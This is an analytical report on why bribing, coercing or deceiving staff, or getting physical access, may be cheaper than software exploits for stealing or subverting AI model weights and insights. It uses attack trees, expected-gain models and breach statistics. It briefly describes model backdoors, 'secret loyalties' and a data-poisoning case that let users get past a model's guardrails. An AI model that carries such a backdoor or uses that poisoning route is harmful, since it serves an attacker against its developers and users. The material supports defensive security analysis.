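# Physical and social attacks as cheaper routes than software exploits for compromising AI systems and their operators

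## What is a physical or social attack on an AI system?

A physical or social attack on an AI system is an attempt to steal, alter, command or disable it through the people who run it, the buildings that house it or the hardware it runs on. A software exploit, by contrast, is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to gain access its owner did not allow. A spy can get the same file either by breaking the program that guards it or by paying someone who regularly opens it.

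The targets are developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large AI models, and operators, which run models that they or others have trained. These organisations have the same security problems as any technology company, but they also hold a few extremely valuable secrets, some of which are very easy to carry. Foreign governments seem to be aware of this. In October 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a criminal charge against an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder. A month later, Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that AI companies were recruiting former intelligence officers to defend themselves.

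### What an attacker may want

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight theft, treats the weights as the main target because running a stolen copy costs much less than reproducing the weights. Reproducing them takes all the computing, data and know-how that went into the original. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief needs only the model's architecture and computers to run the copy, and it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The size of the weights offers some protection, because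 they fill terabytes and moving that much data out of a company unnoticed is hard.

Algorithmic insights have no such protection. These are the techniques and know-how developers use to build better systems, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such advances halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of the best insights are tiny, and experts at the study's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief can use stolen weights at once but needs computers, data and engineers to benefit from a stolen training method, which can then be used again for every later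 model.

Attackers mostly want credentials, such as passwords, encryption keys and login tokens, for what they give access to, and some are much more valuable than others. RAND's interviewees pointed out that a few people in operations or legal departments may hold emergency access that bypasses several layers of defence at once, and that some of those people are not especially technical.

Computing power is itself worth stealing. Attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many AI companies use to run their workloads, and used the stolen computing time to mine cryptocurrency.

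The last asset is the authority to decide what a company trains, what it deploys and which safeguards stay on. An attacker who controls the person with that authority may not need to steal any files.

### Stealing, altering, commanding and disabling

Information security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker breaks confidentiality by stealing secrets, integrity by tampering with the system, and availability by stopping the system from working when its owner needs it.

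*AI Integrity*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides attacks that alter a model into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. Subversion can be as crude as a political slant, but it can also be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on, or a "secret loyalty", where the model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. IAPS gives a real example of a backdoor. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without access to DeepSeek's staff or premises, planted malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from the text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

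Commanding means getting the system, or the people entitled to run it, to act on the attacker's orders. It fits none of the three properties well. If someone blackmails the manager who approves model releases, the weights are still secret, nobody has tampered with them and the servers are up, yet the company no longer controls its own model. Commanding also requires a more lasting hold than stealing, which needs access only once. The blackmailer needs the manager to keep obeying, perhaps for months, among colleagues who may grow suspicious.

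Disabling an AI system can mean destroying its machines, cutting their power or keeping the operators away from them. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. Attackers can use this kind of force either to command a system or to disable it.

The published evidence covers these aims unevenly. Both RAND studies focus on theft, so their findings apply much less directly to commanding or disabling an AI system.

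### Six routes

A route, or attack vector, is one way of reaching the attacker's goal. RAND's first study lists 38 of them in nine categories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44. Six broad routes are enough for most of the argument. The examples in the table all come from RAND's collection of real cases, few of which involve AI companies.

| Route | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
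| Software exploit | Uses a flaw in a program | Spies got into the iPhones of staff at the security firm Kaspersky with four zero-days, flaws for which the maker had no fix yet |
| Social engineering | Deceives a person into giving access or information | An intruder entered Uber's systems in 2022 by way of deceptive messages tailored to the target |
| Bribery | Pays or rewards a person for help | US authorities arrested two Navy sailors in 2023 for allegedly passing military information to China for money |
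| Planted staff | Gets an agent into a job with access | Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union |
| Coercion | Threatens or inflicts harm | Russia allegedly threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers who would not spy for it |
| Physical access | Reaches the machine or the building | Robbers incapacitated the guard at a Chicago data facility and carried off server equipment |

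Four of these routes work through a person: social engineering, bribery, coercion and planting an employee. Someone deceived by social engineering does not realise that an attacker is involved. Someone who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat usually does, and acts for the reward or out of fear. A planted employee works for the attacker from the start. *Cryptanalysis*, a teaching text from Coastal Carolina University, makes the same distinction between coercion and social engineering: a coercive attacker forces the holder to give up the key, while a social engineer poses as someone with a legitimate reason to have it. The text also counts legal compulsion as coercion, citing a British law of 2000 under which a person who refuses to decrypt data for the police can go to prison for up to five years.

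Two terms apply to more than one category in the table. An insider is someone with legitimate access who uses it for an outsider or for private ends, whether because of money, fear, conviction or a long-laid plan. Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is the espionage term for getting information or access through people, including by bribery, extortion, seduction and planting staff.

RAND acknowledges that the boundaries are "fuzzy". A recruiter can lie about who is asking and why, or disguise a bribe as a fee for trying out a new product, so bribery can also involve deception. The classification of social engineering matters more when counting attack routes. RAND puts it under stolen credentials, among the digital categories, and reserves human intelligence for bribes, extortion and the like. A deceptive email is therefore a cyberattack in RAND's scheme but a social attack by the definitions used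 here, because it relies on an error of human judgement. Comparisons of "human" and "technical" attacks depend on which convention the figures follow, since phishing is so common that moving it from one category to the other can reverse the result.

### Borderline cases and chains

Suppose an attacker tricks an employee out of a password, then enters it on a login page that, because of a bug, doesn't ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone. The attacker needed both the deception and the software flaw to get in. A breach report that classifies attacks by how they began will list this one as social engineering, while one that classifies them by which defence failed will list it as an exploit. It makes sense to classify each step separately and work out the cost of the whole sequence.

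In the breach of LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, the attacker exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer, installed a program that recorded keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach the company's sensitive material. This was a software exploit, but the attacker chose the computer because of who owned it.

A real campaign will typically chain several routes from different categories, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Stuxnet, the operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four zero-days. According to press reports that RAND cites, the operation also attacked five suppliers and set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device. It needed both the exploits and someone to carry them in.

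In the OpenAI case, an insider allegedly combined several methods of attack. The complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), alleges that an engineer employed since July 2025 hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter. Staff found it about two days later. Officials believe he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reported that prosecutors have since alleged that he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. None of this has been proven, but the alleged attack used legitimate employment, unauthorised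 entry to a room, a planted device and an ordinary file-sharing service, and nothing in these accounts involves a software exploit.

The route also depends on which asset the attacker wants. A microphone can pick up an insight that fits in a few sentences, but not terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six routes to the older list specifically for insights. Five involve watching people, drawing them out in conversation or learning from former employees, and the sixth is a form of data poisoning.

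### "Rubber-hose cryptanalysis"

The slogan for the idea that people are easier to break than machines began as an aside in an online argument. On 14 October 1990, in *Cryptography and the Law*, a discussion on the sci.crypt newsgroup, Wayner (1990) imagined a 21st-century police officer who seizes a criminal's hard disk and finds it encrypted, but the suspect refuses to hand over the key. Wayner worried that governments would respond to such cases by banning strong encryption.

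Marcus Ranum, later known for early work on firewalls, thought the worry was silly. His first reply suggested that a clever officer could plant a tiny camera and watch the suspect type the password, which is a physical attack. He posted his better-known message about half an hour later, on 16 October. He argued that a ban would be pointless because a serious conspirator would happily accept a minor conviction for using illegal encryption and keep the plot secret. To get the plan, the police would have to resort to "the rubber-hose technique of cryptanalysis", which meant beating the soles of the suspect's feet until he gave up the key. Ranum said this takes a "surprisingly short time and is quite computationally inexpensive".

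The joke depends on cryptographers' practice of rating a cipher by the number of computations needed to break it. Coastal Carolina University's text gives the example of a 28-character passphrase made up of lower-case letters and spaces. A machine that tried a billion random combinations a second would need about 10²³ years for an even chance of finding it. The rubber hose needs no computations, so it scores zero on this measure. But Ranum's quip leaves out the risk of prison, the difficulty of getting hold of the right person, and the possibility that the person doesn't know the key.

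In *The Best Defense Against Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis*, on Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow credits Ranum with coining the phrase "rubber-hose cryptanalysis", whose meaning has since broadened. The *rubber-hose cryptanalysis* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, calls it "shorthand for any method of coercion". A 2000 conference paper on Publius, a censorship-resistant publishing system, applies it to threats, torture and blackmail in a passage headed *Rubber-Hose cryptanalysis*. In that passage, an attacker may force the victim to delete a document as well as reveal a password, so the phrase already covered forcing people to act, not just extracting secrets from them.

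A 2012 research paper makes the joke's point seriously. Its abstract, which Schneier quotes in *Subconscious Keys*, calls coercion attacks "often the easiest way to defeat cryptography". Coastal Carolina University's text similarly describes non-technical methods in general as often more convenient. Neither passage gives a price or a success rate.

The claim under test is that attackers who target AI developers and operators take the cheapest route to what they want, and that this route is often a person or a building. Analysts often model the first part, how attackers choose, with attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes to a goal. The second part depends on what each route actually costs, so it could be true for one asset or aim and false for another. It seems plausible for stealing an insight that fits in a sentence, but less so for altering a model, since Pliny did that with some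 text on a public website.

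## Why would an attacker take the cheapest route?

The argument that attackers will choose people or buildings over software has four premises:

1. Several routes lead to the same goal.
2. The attacker knows roughly what each route costs.
3. The attacker takes the route that costs least.
4. If the defender makes that route harder, the attacker moves to the next cheapest.

If all four premises hold, knowing what each attack costs is enough to predict which one an attacker will choose. When threatening an engineer costs less than buying a zero-day, the attacker will threaten the engineer. The saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link relies on the same premises, and it implies that a company wastes whatever it spends on the other links. Each premise holds some of the time. The least reliable is that attackers minimise cost, because a cheap attack can still be poor value.

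### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gave the argument its usual form. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it as branches below. Some branches are alternatives, such as a burglar picking a safe's lock or cutting through its door. Others are steps that the burglar must complete together. To overhear the combination, for example, he must listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud.

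Once the analyst has assigned a cost to each of the lowest branches, they can calculate the cost of each branch above. A branch that offers alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, min(c₁, c₂, …), and a branch that requires every step costs the sum of the steps, c₁ + c₂ + ….

In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, which Schneier presumes is the price of hiring thugs to make threats. The raise adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe, because the attacker would switch from bribery to threats.

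A small tree for stealing a model's weights might look like this, with every figure invented:

- Get a usable copy of the weights: $20,000, the cheapest of three alternatives
  - Software exploit: $600,000, the sum of two steps
    - Obtain a working exploit: $500,000
    - Reach the weights and copy them out: $100,000
  - Bribery: $100,000, the sum of two steps
    - Find and approach an employee with access: $20,000
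    - Pay the employee to copy the weights: $80,000
  - Coercion: $20,000, the sum of two steps
    - Find an employee with access: $15,000
    - Make the threat: $5,000

By this reasoning, the attacker would threaten an employee, and the company would gain nothing by making exploits more expensive. Ranum's rubber-hose joke has the same logic, but it is about computation rather than money.

Schneier made a similar point about PGP, an email encryption program. Recording a victim's keystrokes or altering the program on their hard drive was much easier than breaking the encryption key. An attacker who could do either had no reason to care whether the key was 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, though people worried about the difference.

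The weakest-link rule applies only to alternatives, though. All three branches of the weights tree require moving terabytes of data out of the company. If the company could add $1 million to the cost of that step, whoever attempts it, the cheapest attack would rise from $20,000 to $1.02 million and the attacker would have no easier branch to move to. The economist Hal Varian drew the general distinction in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). A system's reliability can depend on the least effort that anyone puts in, which is the weakest-link case and resembles a room with five doors. It can also depend on everyone's efforts added together, which is closer to having five locked doors in a row.

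Attack trees can also be incomplete. Schneier recommended circulating a draft, for months if necessary, and accepted that it might still miss an attack. RAND assumes that attackers, especially states, have methods that security experts don't know about. A missing attack can only make the true cost lower than the calculated one, so a defender should treat the figure at the top of the tree as an upper limit, provided the other costs are right.

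### From the cheapest route to the most profitable

Schneier considered more than the cost of an attack. An analyst can also mark each branch of an attack tree with its chance of success or its risk, and then has to consider who the attacker is. Organised criminals may accept the risk of prison, while bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

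expected net gain = pV − c − qL

Here p is the chance of success, V is the prize's value to the attacker, c is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the penalty, expressed in money. The table applies the formula to the three routes in the tree, for a prize worth $5 million. All the numbers are again invented.

| Route | Outlay (c) | Chance of success (p) | Chance of getting caught (q) | Penalty (L) | Net gain | Net gain with no penalty |
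|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploit | $0.6m | 0.40 | 0.05 | $2m | $1.3m | $1.4m |
| Bribe | $0.1m | 0.25 | 0.40 | $2m | $0.35m | $1.15m |
| Coercion | $0.02m | 0.30 | 0.70 | $5m | −$2.02m | $1.48m |

The exploit has a 40% chance of earning $5 million, which is worth $2 million. Subtracting the $0.6 million outlay and an expected penalty of $0.1 million leaves $1.3 million. This is the best result of any route, even though the exploit is the most expensive. Coercion is the cheapest route but has the worst result, because the coercer expects to win $1.5 million and pay $3.5 million in penalties.

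The last column is for an attacker the law can't reach, such as a foreign intelligence service that works through people its victim's police will never find. Coercion now comes first, as the slogan about rubber hoses implies, but it leads the exploit by only $0.08 million. If coercion's chance of success were 28% instead of 30%, the exploit would be ahead again.

The ranking also depends on the size of the prize. If the weights are worth $100 million to the same attacker, the exploit brings in $39.4 million, coercion about $30 million and the bribe $24.9 million. The attacker then has little reason to save half a million dollars by taking a less reliable route. As a model becomes more valuable, an attack's chance of success matters more than its cost. Penalties also deter less unless they grow with the prize. With the penalties in the table, coercion loses money until the prize is worth about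 $11.7 million, but it is very profitable at $100 million.

An attacker may be beyond the law's reach while the bribed employee is not, which can raise the price of the bribe. An employee who weighed a 40% chance of a $2 million penalty would want at least $0.8 million, ten times the payment in the tree. At that price, an attacker who faces no penalty would gain $0.43 million from the bribe instead of $1.15 million. People often misjudge such risks or have other motives, so some will accept much less, but the attacker can't count on finding one.

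A rich attacker may not have to choose just one route. If the three routes succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries all of them has a 68.5% chance that at least one works. With no penalties, the expected gain is $2.7 million, nearly double that of the best single route. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, since an employee who reports a threat puts the company on guard against the other routes. Even so, asking which route an attacker will choose makes more sense for a criminal on a budget than for a major intelligence service.

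### What the attacker can know

An attacker can often test an exploit on another copy of the same software before using it, but has no equivalent way to test a bribe. The bribe an employee would accept depends on debts, loyalties and fears that are hard to see from outside, and if the attacker guesses wrong, the employee may report the offer to the company's security team.

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Cormac Herley, who studies the economics of cybercrime, treats choosing targets as a classification problem. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 must pay off, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. The task gets rapidly harder as good targets become rarer. Signs that give a 90% chance of having found a good target when one in 100 is good give only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is.

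The same reasoning applies to recruiting an insider. Suppose one in 50 of the employees with access would take a bribe, and the recruiter wants at least an even chance that a person would accept before approaching them. He needs signs that are about 50 times as common among employees who would accept as among those who wouldn't. Herley cites figures showing that a positive screening mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. The recruiter needs a much better test, and has far fewer past cases to build it from.

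Intelligence services sometimes solve this problem by studying people for a long time. The cost of an attack should include that time and the approaches that failed. Herley insists on this for all attacks made for money. The attacker must average the gain over every attempt, and the costs include finding victims and turning access into cash. If one employee in five accepts a $100,000 bribe, and the recruiter has to spend $20,000 on finding and approaching each of the five, the attack costs $200,000, even if none of the four who refused tells anyone.

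### Why most people escape, and why AI developers might not

If attackers always went for the weakest link, far more people would be harmed online. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, pointed out that close to two billion people used the internet, many without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to fall victim in a given year. This is partly because there are so few attackers. Even two million attackers would have a thousand users each to target, so most users never face the determined adversary that security textbooks describe.

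Herley also distinguishes attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. Doubling the number of victims hardly raises the cost of a scalable attack, such as mass phishing emails or a self-spreading virus. A non-scalable attack takes fresh effort for each victim. Herley puts laborious social engineering in this group, along with deceptive messages researched for one recipient and anything that requires getting physically close to the target.

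*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. An attacker who learns the name can empty the account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so an attacker who used this strategy at scale would lose money.

Scale is a real problem for the claim that human routes are cheap. Some of them are cheap to use once but very expensive to use a million times, so software and mass mailings will be cheaper for a criminal who depends on large numbers of victims.

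AI developers are in a different position. Herley argues that effort on a single target is worthwhile only when value is both visible and concentrated in a few places, and the handful of well-known companies holding the most capable models closely fit that description. The thief needs only one success. According to an NSF summary of a talk by Herley, the weakest-link model is still "appropriate in high-assurance settings", which surely include a company that spies want to rob. Competition between independent attackers for the same victims also limits crime, according to the summary, but this limit is weak when the prize is a file, because several thieves can each take a copy.

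Herley's work is explicitly about attackers who want money, and getting into a system doesn't by itself provide any. Herley notes that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves depend on people who will pass the money on in a form that can't be reversed. A criminal with stolen weights would likewise have to find a buyer or build a business on them, whereas a state could use them in its own laboratories. The same weights therefore have a different V for each, and the state can justify a much more expensive attack.

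The boundary between scalable and non-scalable attacks is also moving. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, dates language models' automation of various scams and "social" attacks to 2024. Software that can research a target and hold a conversation removes much of the labour that made personal deception expensive. This lowers the cost of tricking people more than the cost of bribing or threatening them, because an attacker still has to pay for each bribe and may have to spend months watching a person who gives in to a threat.

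### Tools the attacker already has

For an attacker who has already paid for its tools, the relevant figure is marginal cost, the extra expense of using them once more. RAND gives the example of an analyst who might treat the $500,000 needed to buy or develop a Chrome browser exploit as the cost of the attack. That figure is too high for a state that already has a stock of such exploits. RAND adds that these attackers routinely develop capabilities they can use repeatedly.

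In the invented example, suppose the exploit already exists and costs $0.05 million to reuse. Its net gain is then $1.95 million without penalties, compared with $1.48 million for coercion, and $1.85 million with penalties. The exploit has the highest net gain of the three routes in both cases, although it would be the most expensive route for a newcomer.

The size of state programmes suggests how widely they can spread their fixed costs. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The same logic applies to recruiting people, since an intelligence service that already has a willing agent inside a company spends little to get one more document. A price list of new attacks is therefore a poor guide to what the most dangerous attackers will do, though it is a fair guide for newcomers.

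States also have a motive to build up such stocks. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines the director of a US intelligence agency whose staff have just found a flaw in Windows 2000. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency run operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese and get credit for the successful ones. The director would probably never learn of foreign attacks that used the same flaw against Americans.

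Anderson also explains why defenders can't just fix flaws until attackers run out of them. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, an arithmetic slip; the corrected figures make the point stronger.) If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs about a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than the defender's. The numbers are simplified, and Anderson allows that a single fix may remove a whole class of bugs or that engineers can make the critical part of a system small enough to check. But years of ordinary patching probably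 won't, by themselves, drive attackers away from software and towards people.

### Does the attack move when one route closes?

British payment cards provide a clear case of displacement, described by Böhme and Moore (2010). After banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but it rose sharply at foreign cash machines, which lacked the new protection, and in purchases where the buyer never presents the card. The banks had expected fraud in shops to fall, but not that fraudsters would change tactics so quickly.

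Terrorists have also changed tactics in response to security measures. Enders and Sandler, two economists then at Iowa State University, analysed quarterly data on international attacks from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced armed seizures of buildings but increased assassinations in the long run. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an earlier study had found that hijackings fell sharply after American airports installed the detectors in 1973. Enders found that kidnappings and similar attacks had replaced the hijackings roughly one for one, so the total number of incidents did not change.

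In ordinary crime, by contrast, displacement occurs, but two other effects are frequently larger, according to the European Crime Prevention Network's briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022): many offenders who lose an easy target give up, and the benefits of prevention can spread beyond the place that received it. Someone who steals from an unlit industrial estate because it is easy may not look for another after the owners put up lights and a fence.

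Both findings make sense if attackers compare net gains and move to the next route only when it is still worth taking. In the invented example with penalties, a company that closes off the exploit pushes the attacker to the bribe, and the expected gain falls from $1.3 million to $0.35 million. If the company also raises the chance of catching a bribed employee from 40% to 60%, the bribe has an expected loss of $0.05 million. Coercion already had an expected loss, so the attacker gives up even though two of the three routes are still open. An attacker beyond the law's reach would move on to coercion. The terrorists in Enders and Sandler's data resemble this second attacker, and the state services that most worry AI developers probably do too.

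The same point holds in Böhme and Moore's model, which has more routes. Its attacker has 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million. The cheapest costs $15,000, each of the others costs $1,000 more than the last, and a successful attack costs the owner $25,000. The attacker always knows the true costs and attacks only when it is profitable. An owner who also knows the true costs does best to block the 11 cheapest attacks. The attacks then stop, even though 14 routes remain undefended.

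Uncertainty about the costs can make it rational for an owner to let an attack reveal the weakest link and then fix it. With moderate uncertainty, an owner who must build every defence in advance builds 12 and earns a 31.2% return. An owner who can add defences after each attack starts with 9, suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds and earns 52.8%.

That is poor advice for a company guarding model weights. Waiting works in Böhme and Moore's model because each attack takes a small part of the asset and the owner can fix the weakness before the next round. Fixing the weakness doesn't recover stolen weights. Böhme and Moore also warn that their calculation covers only the owner's losses, not those that insecurity causes for everyone else.

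Those outside costs help explain why some routes stay cheap. Anderson compares cash-machine fraud in the US with fraud in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, a US bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in the three European countries the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson and Moore conclude in *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives are becoming as important as technical design.

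An AI company bears only part of the harm if someone misuses its stolen model, so it has too little reason to protect the weights. It may have even less reason to protect staff from threats, since much of that harm falls on employees and their families. Protection at home is also easy to leave out of a security budget. If coercion really is cheap, part of the reason may be that nobody has paid for protection against it.

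### Secrecy, speed, habit and skill

Net gain is a better guide than outlay, but the formula still treats an attack as a single attempt with a fixed reward. The reward often depends on whether the victim notices. A stolen password is worthless once the company changes it, and developers can retrain or withdraw a model that they know an attacker has altered. Copied weights, however, still work after the company discovers the theft. An attacker who wants to control a system therefore needs secrecy much more than one who wants to copy a file. Coercion makes secrecy harder to keep because the person coerced knows about the attack from the start.

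Exploits also depend on secrecy. Reusing one costs little money, but each use gives defenders a chance to find and fix the flaw, and the attacker then loses a tool that might have worked on other targets. A state may therefore save its best exploit for a more important target and send a recruiter instead, even if the exploit would bring a higher net gain on the current job.

Speed matters because AI models become outdated quickly. If the prize in the invented example lost half its value during the year it took to cultivate an employee, the bribe's $0.35 million gain would become a loss of about $0.28 million. Delay makes any slow route less attractive, but it matters more when the target is a particular model than when it is a training method that will be useful for years.

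Habit also influences which route an attacker takes, though it is harder to quantify. An organisation that employs hackers will tend to hack, and one that runs human agents will tend to look for someone to recruit. This is partly rational, since each is using what it has already paid for, but probably not entirely, because departments protect their budgets and managers get the credit for operations run by their own people.

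The cost of an attack depends on the attacker's skill. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an introduction to attack trees for people who run servers, gives cost estimates that assume the attacker has to hire others for each task. For an attacker who is already an expert at breaking into systems, it suggests estimating time instead of money. A talented programmer with no money or contacts may find an exploit cheaper than any bribe, while a criminal gang with plenty of both may find an exploit too expensive.

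## Are software exploits dearer than attacks on people?

Going by published prices, software exploits cost more than attacks on people, sometimes many thousands of times more. But intruders don't mostly use the most expensive exploits against companies, and two leading annual studies of breaches now find that exploits are the most common way in. AI is also making exploits cheaper, especially quickly since the summer of 2026.

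### What an exploit sells for

Brokers buy zero-days from researchers and resell them, often to governments, without telling the software's maker. Some publish what they will pay, and TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveys these price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $5 million to $7 million for a set of exploits that takes over an iPhone without its owner tapping anything, and $5 million for the Android equivalent. A set for the Chrome browser that needs one click from the victim is listed at $2 million to $3 million.

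These offers have risen. In 2019 another broker, Zerodium, was offering up to $2.5 million for Android exploits and had just cut its iPhone price to $2 million, according to a memo by CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' computer security team. CERT-EU thought Android exploits might have become more expensive than iPhone ones because Android's security was improving. If the same explanation holds for later rises, phones and browsers have become harder to break, which would give attackers a reason to target people instead. Demand also affects offers. The Russian broker Operation Zero raised its offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023 and attributed the increase to high demand, SecurityWeek reported.

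However, a broker can advertise a huge sum to attract sellers and rarely pay it. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which grades each figure by the evidence behind it, marks the $20 million and Zerodium's $2.5 million as "offer only". Better-documented figures can be much lower. The paper gives a fairly high grade to press reports that the security firm Azimuth received $900,000 for getting the FBI into the iPhone of one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting.

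A company's network can also be much cheaper to break into than its employees' phones. TrendAI found that Crowdfense pays far less for flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls, which sit between a network and the internet. The compilation includes an exploit for one make of firewall, advertised on a forum for $30,000. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report by Google's incident-response firm, the flaws that intruders used most often in 2025 were zero-days in business software on internet-facing servers. A phone exploit would suit a spy who wants to overhear AI researchers talking, but someone trying to steal terabytes of model weights would probably start with the servers and firewalls.

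The yearly cost of an exploit depends on how long it keeps working as well as on its price. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that the flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. Outsiders independently discovered only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. A $2.5 million exploit with the average lifetime would cost about $360,000 a year, and its owner could spread that over many targets. But the study predates AI models that can find flaws by themselves, so lifetimes are probably shorter today.

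### What a stolen login sells for

Stolen access costs much less. In 2020 the security firm Digital Shadows surveyed criminal marketplaces and found an average asking price of about $15 for one account's login. Sellers who claimed to have administrator access to a company's whole network asked about $3,100 on average.

| Item | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone takeover, no action by the owner | $5m–$7m | Broker's offer, early 2026 |
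| Android takeover, no action by the owner | $5m | Broker's offer, early 2026 |
| Chrome takeover, one click by the victim | $2m–$3m | Broker's offer, early 2026 |
| Getting into one iPhone for the FBI | $900,000 | Payment reported by the press |
| Exploit for one make of firewall | $30,000 | Asking price on a forum |
| Administrator access to a company network | About $3,100 | Average asking price, 2020 |
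| Login to one account | About $15 | Average asking price, 2020 |

The table exaggerates the advantage of going through people. A $15 login opens whichever account a thief happened to collect. An attacker targeting a particular AI developer has to hope that somebody is selling a login to that company and that it works without a second proof of identity. If nobody is selling one, the attacker has to deceive or bribe a particular employee, and no marketplace lists a price for that. Exploits are also limited to some extent, since a flaw in one make of firewall is useless against a company that uses another. But unlike a login, which works on only one company, an exploit for widely used software works on every company that runs it.

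It's also debatable whether buying a stolen login is an attack on a person. Mandiant's category of stolen credentials covers passwords that malware has collected and passwords that somebody accidentally left exposed in a database or code repository. Nobody had to deceive anyone to get the exposed passwords.

### How intruders get in

If attacking people were the cheapest route and attackers took it, most breaches should start with a person. The largest published dataset on breaches comes from the US telecommunications company Verizon. The 2026 edition of its Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025.

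Exploits were the first step in 31% of the breaches and stolen credentials in 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's summary, *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) noted that this was the first time stolen credentials had lost first place in the 19-year history of Verizon's report. The share for exploits had risen quickly, from 14% in the 2024 edition to 20% in the 2025 edition, when they were just behind stolen credentials at 22% and ahead of phishing at 16%.

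Mandiant's figures for 2025 come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations that year. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, accounting for 32% of the cases in which Mandiant could tell how the intruder got in. Their share has been fairly steady, at 32% in 2022, 38% in 2023 and 33% in 2024. Email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9% between 2024 and 2025. Deception by telephone has partly taken their place and now ranks second.

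Exploits lead every other single route by a wide margin in both datasets, and in Mandiant's data that lead isn't recent. This is strong evidence against the general claim that attackers find people easier to attack than software.

However, the comparison depends heavily on how one groups the other routes. The table shows Mandiant's full list for 2025 and separate figures for intrusions into cloud systems, which are computers and software that a company rents over the internet. The cloud figures come from SecurityWeek's summary of the same report, which gives shares for only six of the routes.

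| First step | All investigations | Cloud intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Access from an earlier intruder | 10% | – |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Compromised or malicious website | 8% | – |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% |
| Access through another company | 5% | 17% |
| Other | 13% | – |

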